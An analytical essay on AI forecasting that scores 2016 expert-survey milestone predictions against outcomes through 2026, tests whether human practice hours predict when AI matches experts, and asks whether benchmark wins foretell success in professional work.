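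How the question was asked could move a forecast date by more than a decade. Respondents asked for years typically gave AI an even chance of writing a good high-school history essay by 2023, while those asked for probabilities typically didn't do so until 2036. The published date, 2026, combines the two. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting curves to the answers and combining those curves both require judgment.

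### Thirteen forecasts and their outcomes

The forecast years below come from adding the survey's medians to 2016.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels | 2019 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Probably 2019 | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-store employee | 2022 | Apparently not yet | Too early |
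| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, using only video of the screen | 2022 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transcribe varied accents in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | Probably about 2024 | About right |
| Translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation | 2024 | Between 2023 and 2025 | About right |
| Outscore professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020 | Too late |
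| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | Probably 2023 | Too late |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | Not yet | Not due |
| Write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam | 2050 | 2025 | Too late |
| Do a surgeon's job | 2053 | Not yet | Not due |
| Routinely devise and prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | Proofs in 2026, devising unclear | Probably too late |

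Several of these verdicts depend on the exact wording. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 but never entered the World Series of Poker, whose main event is a tournament with thousands of players. AlphaStar reached expert level at StarCraft II that year, but it hadn't shown it could beat the very best players, and it received data from the game instead of video. The Angry Birds verdict is unclear because most programs in the game's annual AI competition came from university teams, and their results don't show what a leading lab could have done.

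The standard for translation was low, since programs were compared with untrained bilinguals. They had probably passed it before 2025, by which time they were beating professional translators from English into Czech and Chinese and coming close in Egyptian Arabic. For transcription, a version of Whisper released in 2024 beat ordinary listeners in loud noise, but the experiment leaves some doubt about accented speech.

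The Atari milestone allowed unlimited practice, and in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human score on all 57 games in the standard set. For essays, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 earned the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essay questions. The novel is the hardest to judge, because sales depend on publicity and the author's fame as well as the writing.

### Wrong dates and wrong order

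The order of a set of forecasts can be right even if the dates are wrong. If every milestone had arrived exactly five years early, subtracting five years from each forecast date would have corrected them all, but shifting every date by the same amount can't correct a wrong order.

The results so far are only weak evidence that researchers' 2016 forecasts were too late in general. The table shows AI reaching several milestones years early, but a milestone forecast for 2050 can only appear among the successes in 2026 if the forecast was too late. A fairer test uses only the milestones due by 2026. Six of those have a reasonably clear outcome, and AI reached five of them on time or early, allowing a year's uncertainty for translation and transcription. Each date was meant to have a 50% chance of being met, so we would expect about three. Six fair coin flips give five or more heads about 11%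 of the time.

Researchers did worse at predicting the order. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, about 0 for a random one and −1 for one that is exactly backward. Adding the Putnam to those six tasks gives seven tasks and 21 pairs. Researchers ordered 11 pairs correctly and 9 incorrectly, and one pair is too close to call, so the correlation is (11 − 9) / 21, or about 0.1. The result is the same whichever date from 2023 to 2025 is used for translation.

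The laundry task accounts for five of the nine errors. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.4, which is better than guessing but still weak. With so few tasks, chance could easily produce either figure.

This calculation leaves out truck driving and surgery because respondents answered questions about jobs very differently from questions about tasks. The combined 2016 forecast gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task within 45 years, but put the same chance of their being able to do every job at 122 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. AI Impacts warns against combining the task and job forecasts into one timeline.

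### Laundry and the Putnam

The survey's median forecasts were 5.6 years for folding laundry and 33.8 years for the Putnam. Respondents had little doubt that laundry would come first. Those who gave probabilities typically put the chance of success within ten years at 55% for laundry and 5% for the Putnam. If the two were independent, there would be about a 2% chance (0.05 × 0.45) that AI would match the best Putnam entrants by 2026 without mastering laundry-folding.

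In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best student scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, and the model used a lot of computing power. But perfect Olympiad scores and proofs of open conjectures in 2026 leave little doubt that AI meets the standard.

Robots trained specifically to fold clothes can do it, but in public demonstrations they have usually been much slower than a store employee. In XDOF's robot tests, general models couldn't spread out a T-shirt until autumn 2026. Even if a lab reached the survey's standard tomorrow, the folding forecast would have been more than four years too early, while the Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late.

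The respondents may have judged difficulty partly by how hard people find each task. Almost anyone can fold a shirt, while most Putnam entrants solve very few of the problems. Moravec warned against this mistake in 1988. Judging difficulty this way also overlooks that a mathematics answer is much easier to score than a folded shirt.

Laundry is the only physical task in the table whose predicted date has passed, and one task isn't enough to show that researchers were too optimistic about physical skills in general. The evidence that they were too pessimistic about mathematics is much stronger, because later surveys included it again.

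### What later surveys changed

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which expectations had changed most for writing since 2016. Respondents expected a bestselling AI novel by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey. The paper's 2059 figure is ten years later than the forecast originally published, probably because the paper combined the answers differently. Forecasts for assembling LEGO and composing a hit song also moved earlier. The broadest forecast hardly moved, even though the new survey asked only about AI outperforming the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

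The original organizers repeated their survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers to the 2023 survey. The forecast date for machines beating people at every task had barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the single year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

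Forecasts for individual tasks changed less. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for the 32 original milestones moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Since about a year had also passed, the expected wait fell by about two years.

The 2023 respondents still expected AI to do physical work before hard mathematics. They expected a robot to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, and AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, in 27. AI solved one in about three years, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. That November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof, found with Claude, of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis. When respondents named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and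 mathematics, followed by science. No manual trade, such as construction or repair, was in the top five, although respondents may have been thinking of their own work.

Respondents to a further survey in December 2024 expected AI to solve such a problem in about 2054, a few years later than the 2023 forecast. AI solved one less than two years after the December 2024 survey.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the surveys' methods. The 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, which is reasonable for its size, and the invitation did not say that the questions would cover AI's risks. But the *FAQ* advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. Researchers' forecasts can be wrong even when a survey samples them well.

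### Scoring recent forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

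Todd's own forecasts were more bullish than most but still fell behind on mathematics and programming.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

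Todd had also put the chance of AI solving a major unsolved mathematics problem by December 2027 at only 7%, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. Another mistake was to think of progress in percentage points. Suppose a model's score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Adding two points a year would give 10% after three more years, but doubling each year would give 32%.

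Forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete have also been too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents predicted the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Todd finds that AI had already reached three hours in April. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks in 2028 and the median expert in 2030, so superforecasters didn't predict the slowest progress on every question.

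A collection of bolder predictions gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled forecasts had come true, the one about an Olympiad gold medal. The other four were too optimistic, including forecasts that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. The site selects the boldest claims, several of them from company leaders, so its small sample doesn't contradict Todd's results.

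Forecast accuracy also varied by subject. Todd's largest errors were in mathematics and programming, where AI has advanced fastest. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. The forecast that AI would replace radiologists failed, even though programs already matched experts at reading some medical images in 2016, because reading images is only one of a radiologist's tasks.

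## Do the hours people must practise predict when AI will overtake them?

The time people need to become expert at a skill is a poor guide to when AI will match them. Chess and plumbing both take roughly ten thousand hours to learn well, but AI beat the world chess champion in 1997 and still can't replace a plumber. The ten-thousand-hour figure is also less reliable than its fame suggests, since some chess players practiced eight times as long as others to reach the same level.

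### Where the figure comes from

In 1973, the psychologists Herbert Simon and William Chase estimated that chess players need 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice to reach master strength, according to *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* (Chang and Lane, 2018). Their estimate predates the study usually credited with the 10,000-hour figure.

Twenty years later, *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Romer, 1993) compared three groups of ten violin students in West Berlin. Professors picked the best students, who might become international soloists, and a second group of good ones. The third group was training to teach music. All 30 estimated how many hours a week they had practiced alone in each year since taking up the violin. By age 20, the best group had averaged a total of more than 10,000 hours, the good group about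 7,800 and the future teachers about 4,600.

These totals are probably too high. The students also kept a diary for a week. The two stronger groups had estimated that they practised alone for 29.8 hours in a typical week, but they recorded 24.3. If they overstated earlier years by the same proportion, 10,000 reported hours would be about 8,200 actual hours.

Ericsson and colleagues studied deliberate practice, which is structured, effortful practice aimed at improving a specific skill. In music, a teacher sets a goal, and the student attempts it repeatedly and hears at once how each attempt went. The researchers concluded that differences in the amount of such practice largely explain differences in performance, even among experts. The 10,000 hours were an average for promising students who had not yet begun their careers, and the study did not identify a number of hours that makes someone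 an expert.

Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *Outliers* (2008) treated the average as a rule and called ten thousand hours "the magic number". Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, reply that there was no evidence for any magic number, and that about 25,000 hours would be more accurate for winners of international piano competitions. They also object that Gladwell counted work and public performances as practice. But Ericsson had helped to spread the idea. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, quote his *Harvard Business Review* article, which said that even the most gifted need at least ten years, or 10,000 hours, before they win international competitions.

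### What later studies found

A repeat of the violin study found that the best students had not practised more than the good ones. Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, interviewed 39 violinists in Cleveland, and the interviewers did not know which group each student belonged to. By age 18 the best students had practised 8,224 hours on average, the good ones 9,844 and the less accomplished 4,558. The gap between the top two groups was small enough to be chance. One of the best students had practised only 3,978 hours by that age and another 14,664.

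*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, 2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants in total to measure how much of the variation in performance goes with variation in practice. This share is the square of the correlation between practice and performance, so a correlation of 0.5 means practice accounts for 25% of the variation. The researchers corrected the results in 2018, and Hambrick and colleagues give the new figures.

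| Field | Share explained by practice, 2014 | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% |
| Music | 21% | 23% |
| Sports | 18% | 20% |
| Education | 4% | 5% |
| Professions | Under 1% | 1% |
| All fields | 12% | 14% |

The figure for professions matters most for forecasting jobs, and it is the weakest. It comes from only seven results covering 321 people.

Ericsson and Harwell argue that many of the 88 studies did not measure deliberate practice at all. Using only the studies that met their criteria, they estimate that practice explains 29% of the variation in performance, or 61% after correcting for measurement error. Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson kept changing the definition, and that an earlier commentary by him rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some he had previously cited as support. Their criticism is fair, but the dispute matters less for forecasting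 than for psychology. A small share means that people with similar amounts of practice can reach very different levels of skill, not that they can skip the practice.

The amount of practice needed to master chess varies widely between players. In a survey of Argentine players, those who had become masters needed about 11,000 hours on average, but the fastest took 3,016 and the slowest 23,608. The Wilson Quarterly (2013) reports that more than 20% of masters needed 5,000 hours or fewer, while many weaker players had passed 10,000 without becoming masters. A forecaster who uses 11,000 hours for chess is therefore relying on an average that many players fall far above or below.

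Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed data on 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates and leading chess players. They found that exceptional young performers and exceptional adults are mostly different people, with an overlap of just over 10%.

The figures for athletes illustrate this. Of 100 athletes who compete internationally as juniors, 18 later do so as adults. Those 18 make up 28% of the athletes who compete internationally as adults, so the adult group has about 64 people. The two groups together contain about 146 people (100 + 64 − 18), and the 18 in both are about 12% of them.

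World-class athletes had also practiced their main sport less than athletes just below them, and had spent more time on other sports. In chess, players who later ranked in the world's top three had been 62 Elo points weaker at age 14 than those who later ranked fourth to tenth, although that comparison covers just 24 players. Macnamara, who worked on the review, says in Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best* that this pattern contradicts the ten-thousand-hour rule.

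In the review, junior internationals were about 49 times as likely as other young athletes to become adult internationals, and most of the world's best had practised a great deal, so it doesn't show that early success or practice is useless. But if time spent on other disciplines helps people reach the top, the hours they spend on the skill itself understate how much training the skill takes.

### Two opposite predictions

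Even if forecasters agreed on how many hours of practice each skill takes, they could draw opposite conclusions about when AI will master it. Long practice may mean that a skill is hard, so AI should master it late. Or it may mean that the skill rewards practice, so a program that can practise far more than any person should master it early.

The second prediction is less obvious, and its best support comes from research on intuition. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident professionals, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose quick judgments were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that experts' intuition deserves trust only when the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and people can learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

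A burning building usually gives some sign before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander can learn to sense the danger. Stock pickers have no such reliable signs to learn from, because if public information reliably predicted a stock's price, the price would already reflect it. People can still learn skills that involve luck, such as poker, because good bets pay off over many hands even though any one of them can lose.

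Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review that sorted professions in a similar way. It found real expertise among chess masters, mathematicians, accountants, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Macnamara similarly found that practice explained 24% of the variation in performance at highly predictable activities such as running, but only 4% at unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft.

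The conditions that let people improve with practice also help a machine learn. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building a good algorithm include a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, and conditions that won't soon change. If people keep improving at something for thousands of hours, it probably has regularities that a program could learn too, and the program can practise much more. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, while a person who spent 10,000 hours playing one-hour games would play only 10,000.

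However, machines also outperform people at tasks where people never become expert. Kahneman and Klein describe an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with those of simple formulas or other mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and worse in only 8. The cues in these tasks were weak, and the rules did better largely because they applied them more consistently than people did. Psychologists had noticed the advantage of such rules by 1954, more than 40 years before a computer beat the world chess champion.

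So machines can also win early where people lack true expertise, which neither prediction allows for. People may keep their lead longest where good cues exist but nobody has recorded them. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a newborn had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, and some of the signs they used were not yet in the medical literature, so a program trained on that literature would have missed them.

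### Testing the predictions on thirteen skills

The table below gives rough estimates of the hours people need to reach expert level. The chess figure is the average from the Argentine survey. The plumbing, radiology and surgery figures are based on the usual length of training in the United States, excluding medical school. The ImageNet figure is the time the better of the two original annotators probably spent on 500 practice images. The figures for Go, poker, interpreting and mathematics are looser guesses.

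| Skill | Hours of practice | AI matched experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 11,000 | 1997 |
| Go | 10,000 or more | 2016 |
| Reading medical images | 10,000 | 2016, for some diseases |
| Two-player poker | 5,000 to 10,000 | 2017 |
| Proving theorems | 15,000 | 2026 |
| Interpreting speech | 5,000 to 10,000 | Unclear |
| Plumbing | 8,000 to 10,000 | Not yet |
| Playing the violin | 10,000 or more | Not yet |
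| Surgery | 15,000 to 20,000 | Not yet |
| Atari games | 2 per game | 2020, for all 57 games |
| Sorting ImageNet photographs | About 10 | 2015 to 2022 |
| Folding laundry | Under 100 | Not yet |
| Loading a dishwasher | Under 10 | Not yet |

Neither prediction fits the results well. Excluding interpreting, AI has matched experts at five of the eight skills that take thousands of hours and at two of the four that take fewer than 100. If robots learned to fold laundry, the second count would rise to three of four, and the shorter skills would be ahead. Chess, Go, radiology, plumbing and the violin all take around 10,000 hours, yet AI overtook people at chess in 1997 and has not yet overtaken them at plumbing.

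A much simpler rule, whether a skill needs manual dexterity, fits every skill in the table. AI has matched experts at all seven skills that don't need it and at none of the five that do. But the rule fails on some skills outside the table. A drone has beaten champion pilots even though flying requires fast physical control, and AI still does badly at designing tests of other AI systems, which requires no physical control.

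The violin fits least well with the idea that AI overtakes people early in skills with good feedback. Ericsson and colleagues chose to study musicians because music teachers had worked out over centuries how to train people, and a violinist hears every wrong note immediately. But as with housework, a robot can't practise quickly without an accurate simulator, and no program can reliably score whether a performance is moving. Few laboratories have tried to build a robot violinist, though Toyota demonstrated one in 2007. A robot that matched a professional would have little commercial value.

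The share of performance explained by practice doesn't predict the order in which AI overtakes people any better than the hours do. AI passed difficult academic exams while robots were still poor at most sports. Going by that share, AI would have overtaken people in music and sports soon after games, and in education much later.

With only twelve clear outcomes, one or two changes could create or remove a pattern, and the cases aren't independent. Self-play contributed to the wins at both Go and poker, for example. The hours also have problems that a longer list wouldn't fix:

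- **The level differs.** The chess figure is for becoming a master, but the date is for beating the world champion. For radiology, both the hours and the date refer to ordinary specialists.
- **Competition raises the hours.** Ericsson and colleagues report that the winning speed at the world typing championship rose from 82 words a minute in 1904 to 147 in 1923. Typing had not become harder, but winning had. Nobody competes seriously at loading dishwashers, so nobody knows how good a person could get after 10,000 hours.
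- **Researchers choose what to work on.** They spent decades on chess and Go partly because mastering them takes people so long. This makes long-practice skills look easier for AI than they would if researchers had picked skills at random.
- **Childhood doesn't count.** A five-year-old who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 22,000 hours of experience with seeing and moving. Folding laundry takes little practice only because people arrive with all of that.

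Counting childhood practice would support the first prediction, because housework would then count as a long-practice skill, much as Moravec's paradox suggests. But children also spend thousands of hours listening to speech, and programs matched professional transcribers on telephone calls in 2017. Counting informal practice also lets forecasters make almost any result fit.

### Training time and exposure to AI

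Data on occupations cover far more cases. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had people rate the tasks in US occupations by whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task counted fully if the model alone was enough, and half if it needed extra software. The table shows the average score for occupations grouped by how much education, training and experience they require.

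| Preparation required | Average exposure |
|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | 6% |
| 3 months to 1 year | 16% |
| 1 to 2 years | 26% |
| 2 to 4 years | 47% |
| Over 4 years | 43% |

This gives only limited support to the prediction that AI succeeds early at skills that take people long practice. Exposure stops rising in the last group, the only one that reaches ten thousand hours, or about five years of full-time work. The type of training also matters. Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship, such as plumbing, were among the least exposed, even though an apprenticeship can take as long as a university degree. Jobs requiring a degree are probably more exposed because they involve more reading and writing, and language models work with text.

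The MIT study of job tasks supports this explanation. It left out purely physical work, and the link with training largely disappeared. Of the job groups shown earlier, language models did best at installation, maintenance and repair, where many jobs don't need a degree, and worst at legal work.

Exposure is also a judgment about what a model could speed up, and a model that halves the time a lawyer spends on a contract has not matched the lawyer. The 2023 ratings left out robots. If robots keep improving, exposure will rise most in manual jobs, whether they take a few weeks to learn or require a five-year apprenticeship.

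## Does beating experts at a skill predict success in the related profession?

Beating experts at a skill has been a poor guide to whether AI will soon do the related professional work. IBM's Watson won a television quiz in 2011 but failed as an adviser on cancer treatment. Programs matched doctors at reading some medical images in 2016, yet US hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. The clearest counterexample is mathematics, where AI disproved a prominent conjecture ten months after achieving a gold-medal score at the Olympiad.

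### A version that could fail

The claim that AI will succeed in a profession once it beats experts at a related skill is hard to refute as usually stated. Almost any task can count as "related", and without a deadline, an AI that has failed so far might still succeed later. A testable version has to specify the skill, the professional task and the time allowed. In the cases below, the time limit is five years, and AI succeeds if employers or clients accept its work without a professional redoing it.

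Testing the hypothesis also requires a base rate, which is how often AI succeeds at professional tasks without first beating experts at a related skill. Suppose AI masters 60% of tasks within five years of beating experts at a related skill. Beating experts is then a useful predictor if AI masters only 30% of other tasks in the same period, but not if it masters 60% of those too.

Burden argues that the main purpose of evaluating AI is prediction, and compares evaluations to the standardized tests universities use in admissions because the scores should predict how applicants will do as students. Universities can check this, which psychologists call predictive validity, by following their students. To check it for AI, researchers would have to list many cases where AI beat experts at a skill, choose the related tasks before knowing the outcomes, and track them alongside similar tasks without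 such a win. No published study appears to have done this.

The best-known cases are a weak substitute, because people remember them for turning out strikingly well or badly.

| Skill | AI's win | Related professional task | Outcome by December 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jeopardy!* quiz | 2011 | Recommending cancer treatment | Failure | IBM sold the business after 11 years |
| Go | 2016 | Predicting protein structure | Success, but the skills are unrelated | 4 years |
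| Reading some medical images | 2016 | A radiologist's job | Failure | Not achieved after 10 years |
| Transcribing telephone calls | 2017 | Paid transcription | Mixed | Unclear |
| Translating some languages | 2023 | Paid translation | Mixed | About 2 years |
| Bar exam | 2023 | Legal work | Mixed, deadline in 2028 | Not yet known |
| Medical licensing exam | 2023 | Treating patients | Mixed, deadline in 2028 | Not yet known |
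| Mathematical Olympiad | 2025 | Settling open problems | Success | 10 months |

Excluding Go, only three of these cases have a clear outcome, and one of them is a success. Three cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, so the details of each case are more informative than the number of successes.

### Watson and cancer treatment

In February 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the two most successful players in the history of *Jeopardy!* It finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter. For each clue, Watson generated many possible answers, searched a large store of text for evidence about each, and pressed the buzzer only if its confidence in the best answer was high enough.

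IBM soon applied the Watson name and some of the technology to medicine. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson adviser and shelved the project in 2016 without using it to treat patients. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained another product, Watson for Oncology, partly on hypothetical patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported, citing internal IBM documents, that the product had made unsafe and incorrect recommendations. IBM agreed to sell its health data business in January 2022.

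At a hospital in Bengaluru, India, Watson for Oncology's suggestions were consistent with those of a panel of specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. But IBM had designed it to reproduce specialists' choices, so this agreement doesn't show that it could improve on them.

Choosing cancer treatments was less like answering quiz clues than it seemed. A quiz clue has one right answer, which is usually in an encyclopedia, but a cancer patient may have several reasonable treatments, and nobody finds out how the untried ones would have worked. Patients' records are also full of abbreviations, gaps and contradictions, while quiz writers make sure that each clue contains what a contestant needs.

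### Go and proteins

DeepMind started working on protein structure in 2016, soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and its program AlphaFold 2 won the field's prediction contest in 2020. AlphaFold 2 learned from known structures, without self-play or AlphaGo's tree search. Being good at Go does not help in biochemistry, though people sometimes describe this history as a game-playing skill leading to a scientific one.

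DeepMind carried its experience of training large neural networks from Go to proteins, along with money and a reputation that attracted scientists. Its mathematics program, AlphaProof, draws more directly on the game-playing work, because it combines search with reinforcement learning much as AlphaZero did. These cases suggest that a win in a game can show that a method is powerful, but not which profession it will affect, since little about Go pointed to proteins in particular.

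### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have now passed. In 2025 US training programs offered a record 1,208 places in radiology, about 4% more than the year before. The Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that his prediction had been too broad and that he had meant it to apply only to image analysis.

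The narrower forecast did much better, since DAMO RADAR outperformed most of the senior radiologists in its reader study.

In a study at three Vancouver hospitals, radiologists spent only about 36% of their working time interpreting images. They spent the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, performing procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI did all the interpretation and nothing else changed, each radiologist could serve 1/0.64, or about 1.56, times as many patients. A 56% increase in demand would then keep all of them employed. In practice, AI saves much less time because a doctor usually has to check the result and sign the report.

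### Translation as paid work

Professional translators may already be losing work. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites the data company Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million projects on the freelance site Upwork in 2025. The number of projects fell in 11 of 12 main categories.

| Type of work on Upwork | Change in projects posted |
|---|---|
| Writing | −32% |
| IT and networking | −27% |
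| Translation | −20% |

Translation fell least of the three categories, even though it has the best evidence that AI matches professionals. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was clearly reducing contracts worth $500 or less, and all three categories include small jobs. Whether people lose work may therefore depend more on the price of a job and how easily a client can do it with a chatbot than on how AI compares with the best professionals.

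The counts also don't show how much of the decline AI caused. Huxiu reports that projects on the site as a whole fell 19.1% in the first half of 2026, so translation projects may have fallen largely because the whole market did. Entry-level projects fell 29.3%. Some of the work has changed rather than disappeared. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets.

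AI's effect on paid transcription work is harder to determine. Video-call programs now transcribe meetings automatically, but few companies ever paid a person to do that, so the growth of automatic transcription doesn't show how many jobs it replaced.

### Exams and practice

OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the US bar exam, which it put at around the 90th percentile. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison group contained many people who were retaking the exam after failing. GPT-4 still passed, but compared only with others who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays, the part of the exam most like a lawyer's work.

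Programs also reached passing scores on US medical licensing exam questions around that time. Researchers at Oxford University then tested whether such knowledge helps the public. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in under 35%, no better than people who used whatever methods they liked. The models are now old, so these figures may have changed. Users often left out important details, and the chatbots didn't always ask for them. An exam can't reveal this problem because its questions already contain the relevant facts.

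An exam that works well for people may not work for AI. Burden gives the example of a dog that scores zero on a written intelligence test, although dogs clearly have some intelligence. Exams probably make the opposite error with language models and overestimate their ability. Examiners don't need to test whether a person can read a client's mood or remember last week's meeting, because someone who can pass the bar exam can almost always do those things too, but a model can pass without these abilities.

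In February 2026, models still failed most tasks in APEX-Agents, a more realistic test of this kind of work, with a top score of 30%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes it as a set of 480 tasks in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Each task takes an expert about two hours, and the agent has to find what it needs among files that include unrelated projects. The professionals who wrote the tasks deliberately made them hard for models, so the score probably understates how well AI would do on a typical day's work.

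Mathematics turned out differently, partly because its contests resemble the profession's central task more closely than tests in most other professions do. Contestants and researchers both have to prove a precise statement, and a proof is valid whoever wrote it.

### Testing professional work directly

Researchers can give AI the work itself instead of inferring professional ability from games or exams. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, contains 1,320 tasks written by professionals, 30 for each of 44 occupations. The tasks include preparing a price quote for a medical equipment company's customer and answering a question about a government savings plan. Other professionals then compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

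Claude Opus 4.1 led the first GDPval results, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-5, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. It won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74%. Graders preferred its work in 60% of comparisons, called 14% ties, and preferred the professional's work in 26%. OpenAI's September announcement of GPT-6 Astra gives scores for several other tests of professional work but not for GDPval.

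Results on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) are very different. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the projects span 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and game development, and are worth more than $140,000 in total. An AI's score is the share of projects on which human judges consider its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

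When the benchmark came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or six. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. According to the paper, none of three examples of Fable 5's work (a ring design, an animated advertisement and a set of bathroom plans) would be acceptable as finished work.

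Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' tasks. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics, building data tools and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, received about the same background information as a new employee, and got one attempt at each task with no human help. The following table compares the best results on these tests and two others.

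| Test | Type of work | Best result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Self-contained office tasks | Won or tied 74% of comparisons | February 2026 |
| Epoch AI's tasks | Research, data and design | Met 65% of requirements | October 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Law, banking and consulting | 30% | February 2026 |
| UC Berkeley's benchmark | Tasks from over 50 industries | About 25% | July 2026 |
| RLI | Freelance projects, mostly visual | 15.8% of projects acceptable | 2026 |

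The Berkeley figures come from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) and The College Fix's *'Far from human level'* (2026). Epoch AI's 65% is the average share of requirements met, not the share of tasks finished, so it can't be compared with the other scores. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on each task if an employee had submitted it. The newer models that Hong tested in November also fell short.

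### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of GDPval comparisons but on only 2.5% of RLI projects, so most of the gap between the two benchmarks can't come from testing different models.

The length of the work alone does not seem to explain the low RLI scores. RLI projects took freelancers 29 hours on average (the median was about 11.5, according to Scale AI), compared with seven hours for a GDPval task, and Brand and Burnham mention length as one reason for the low scores. But the Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on the longer RLI projects than on the shorter ones, and if anything do slightly better. Models still can't do some work that a professional can do quickly, such as writing down music by ear.

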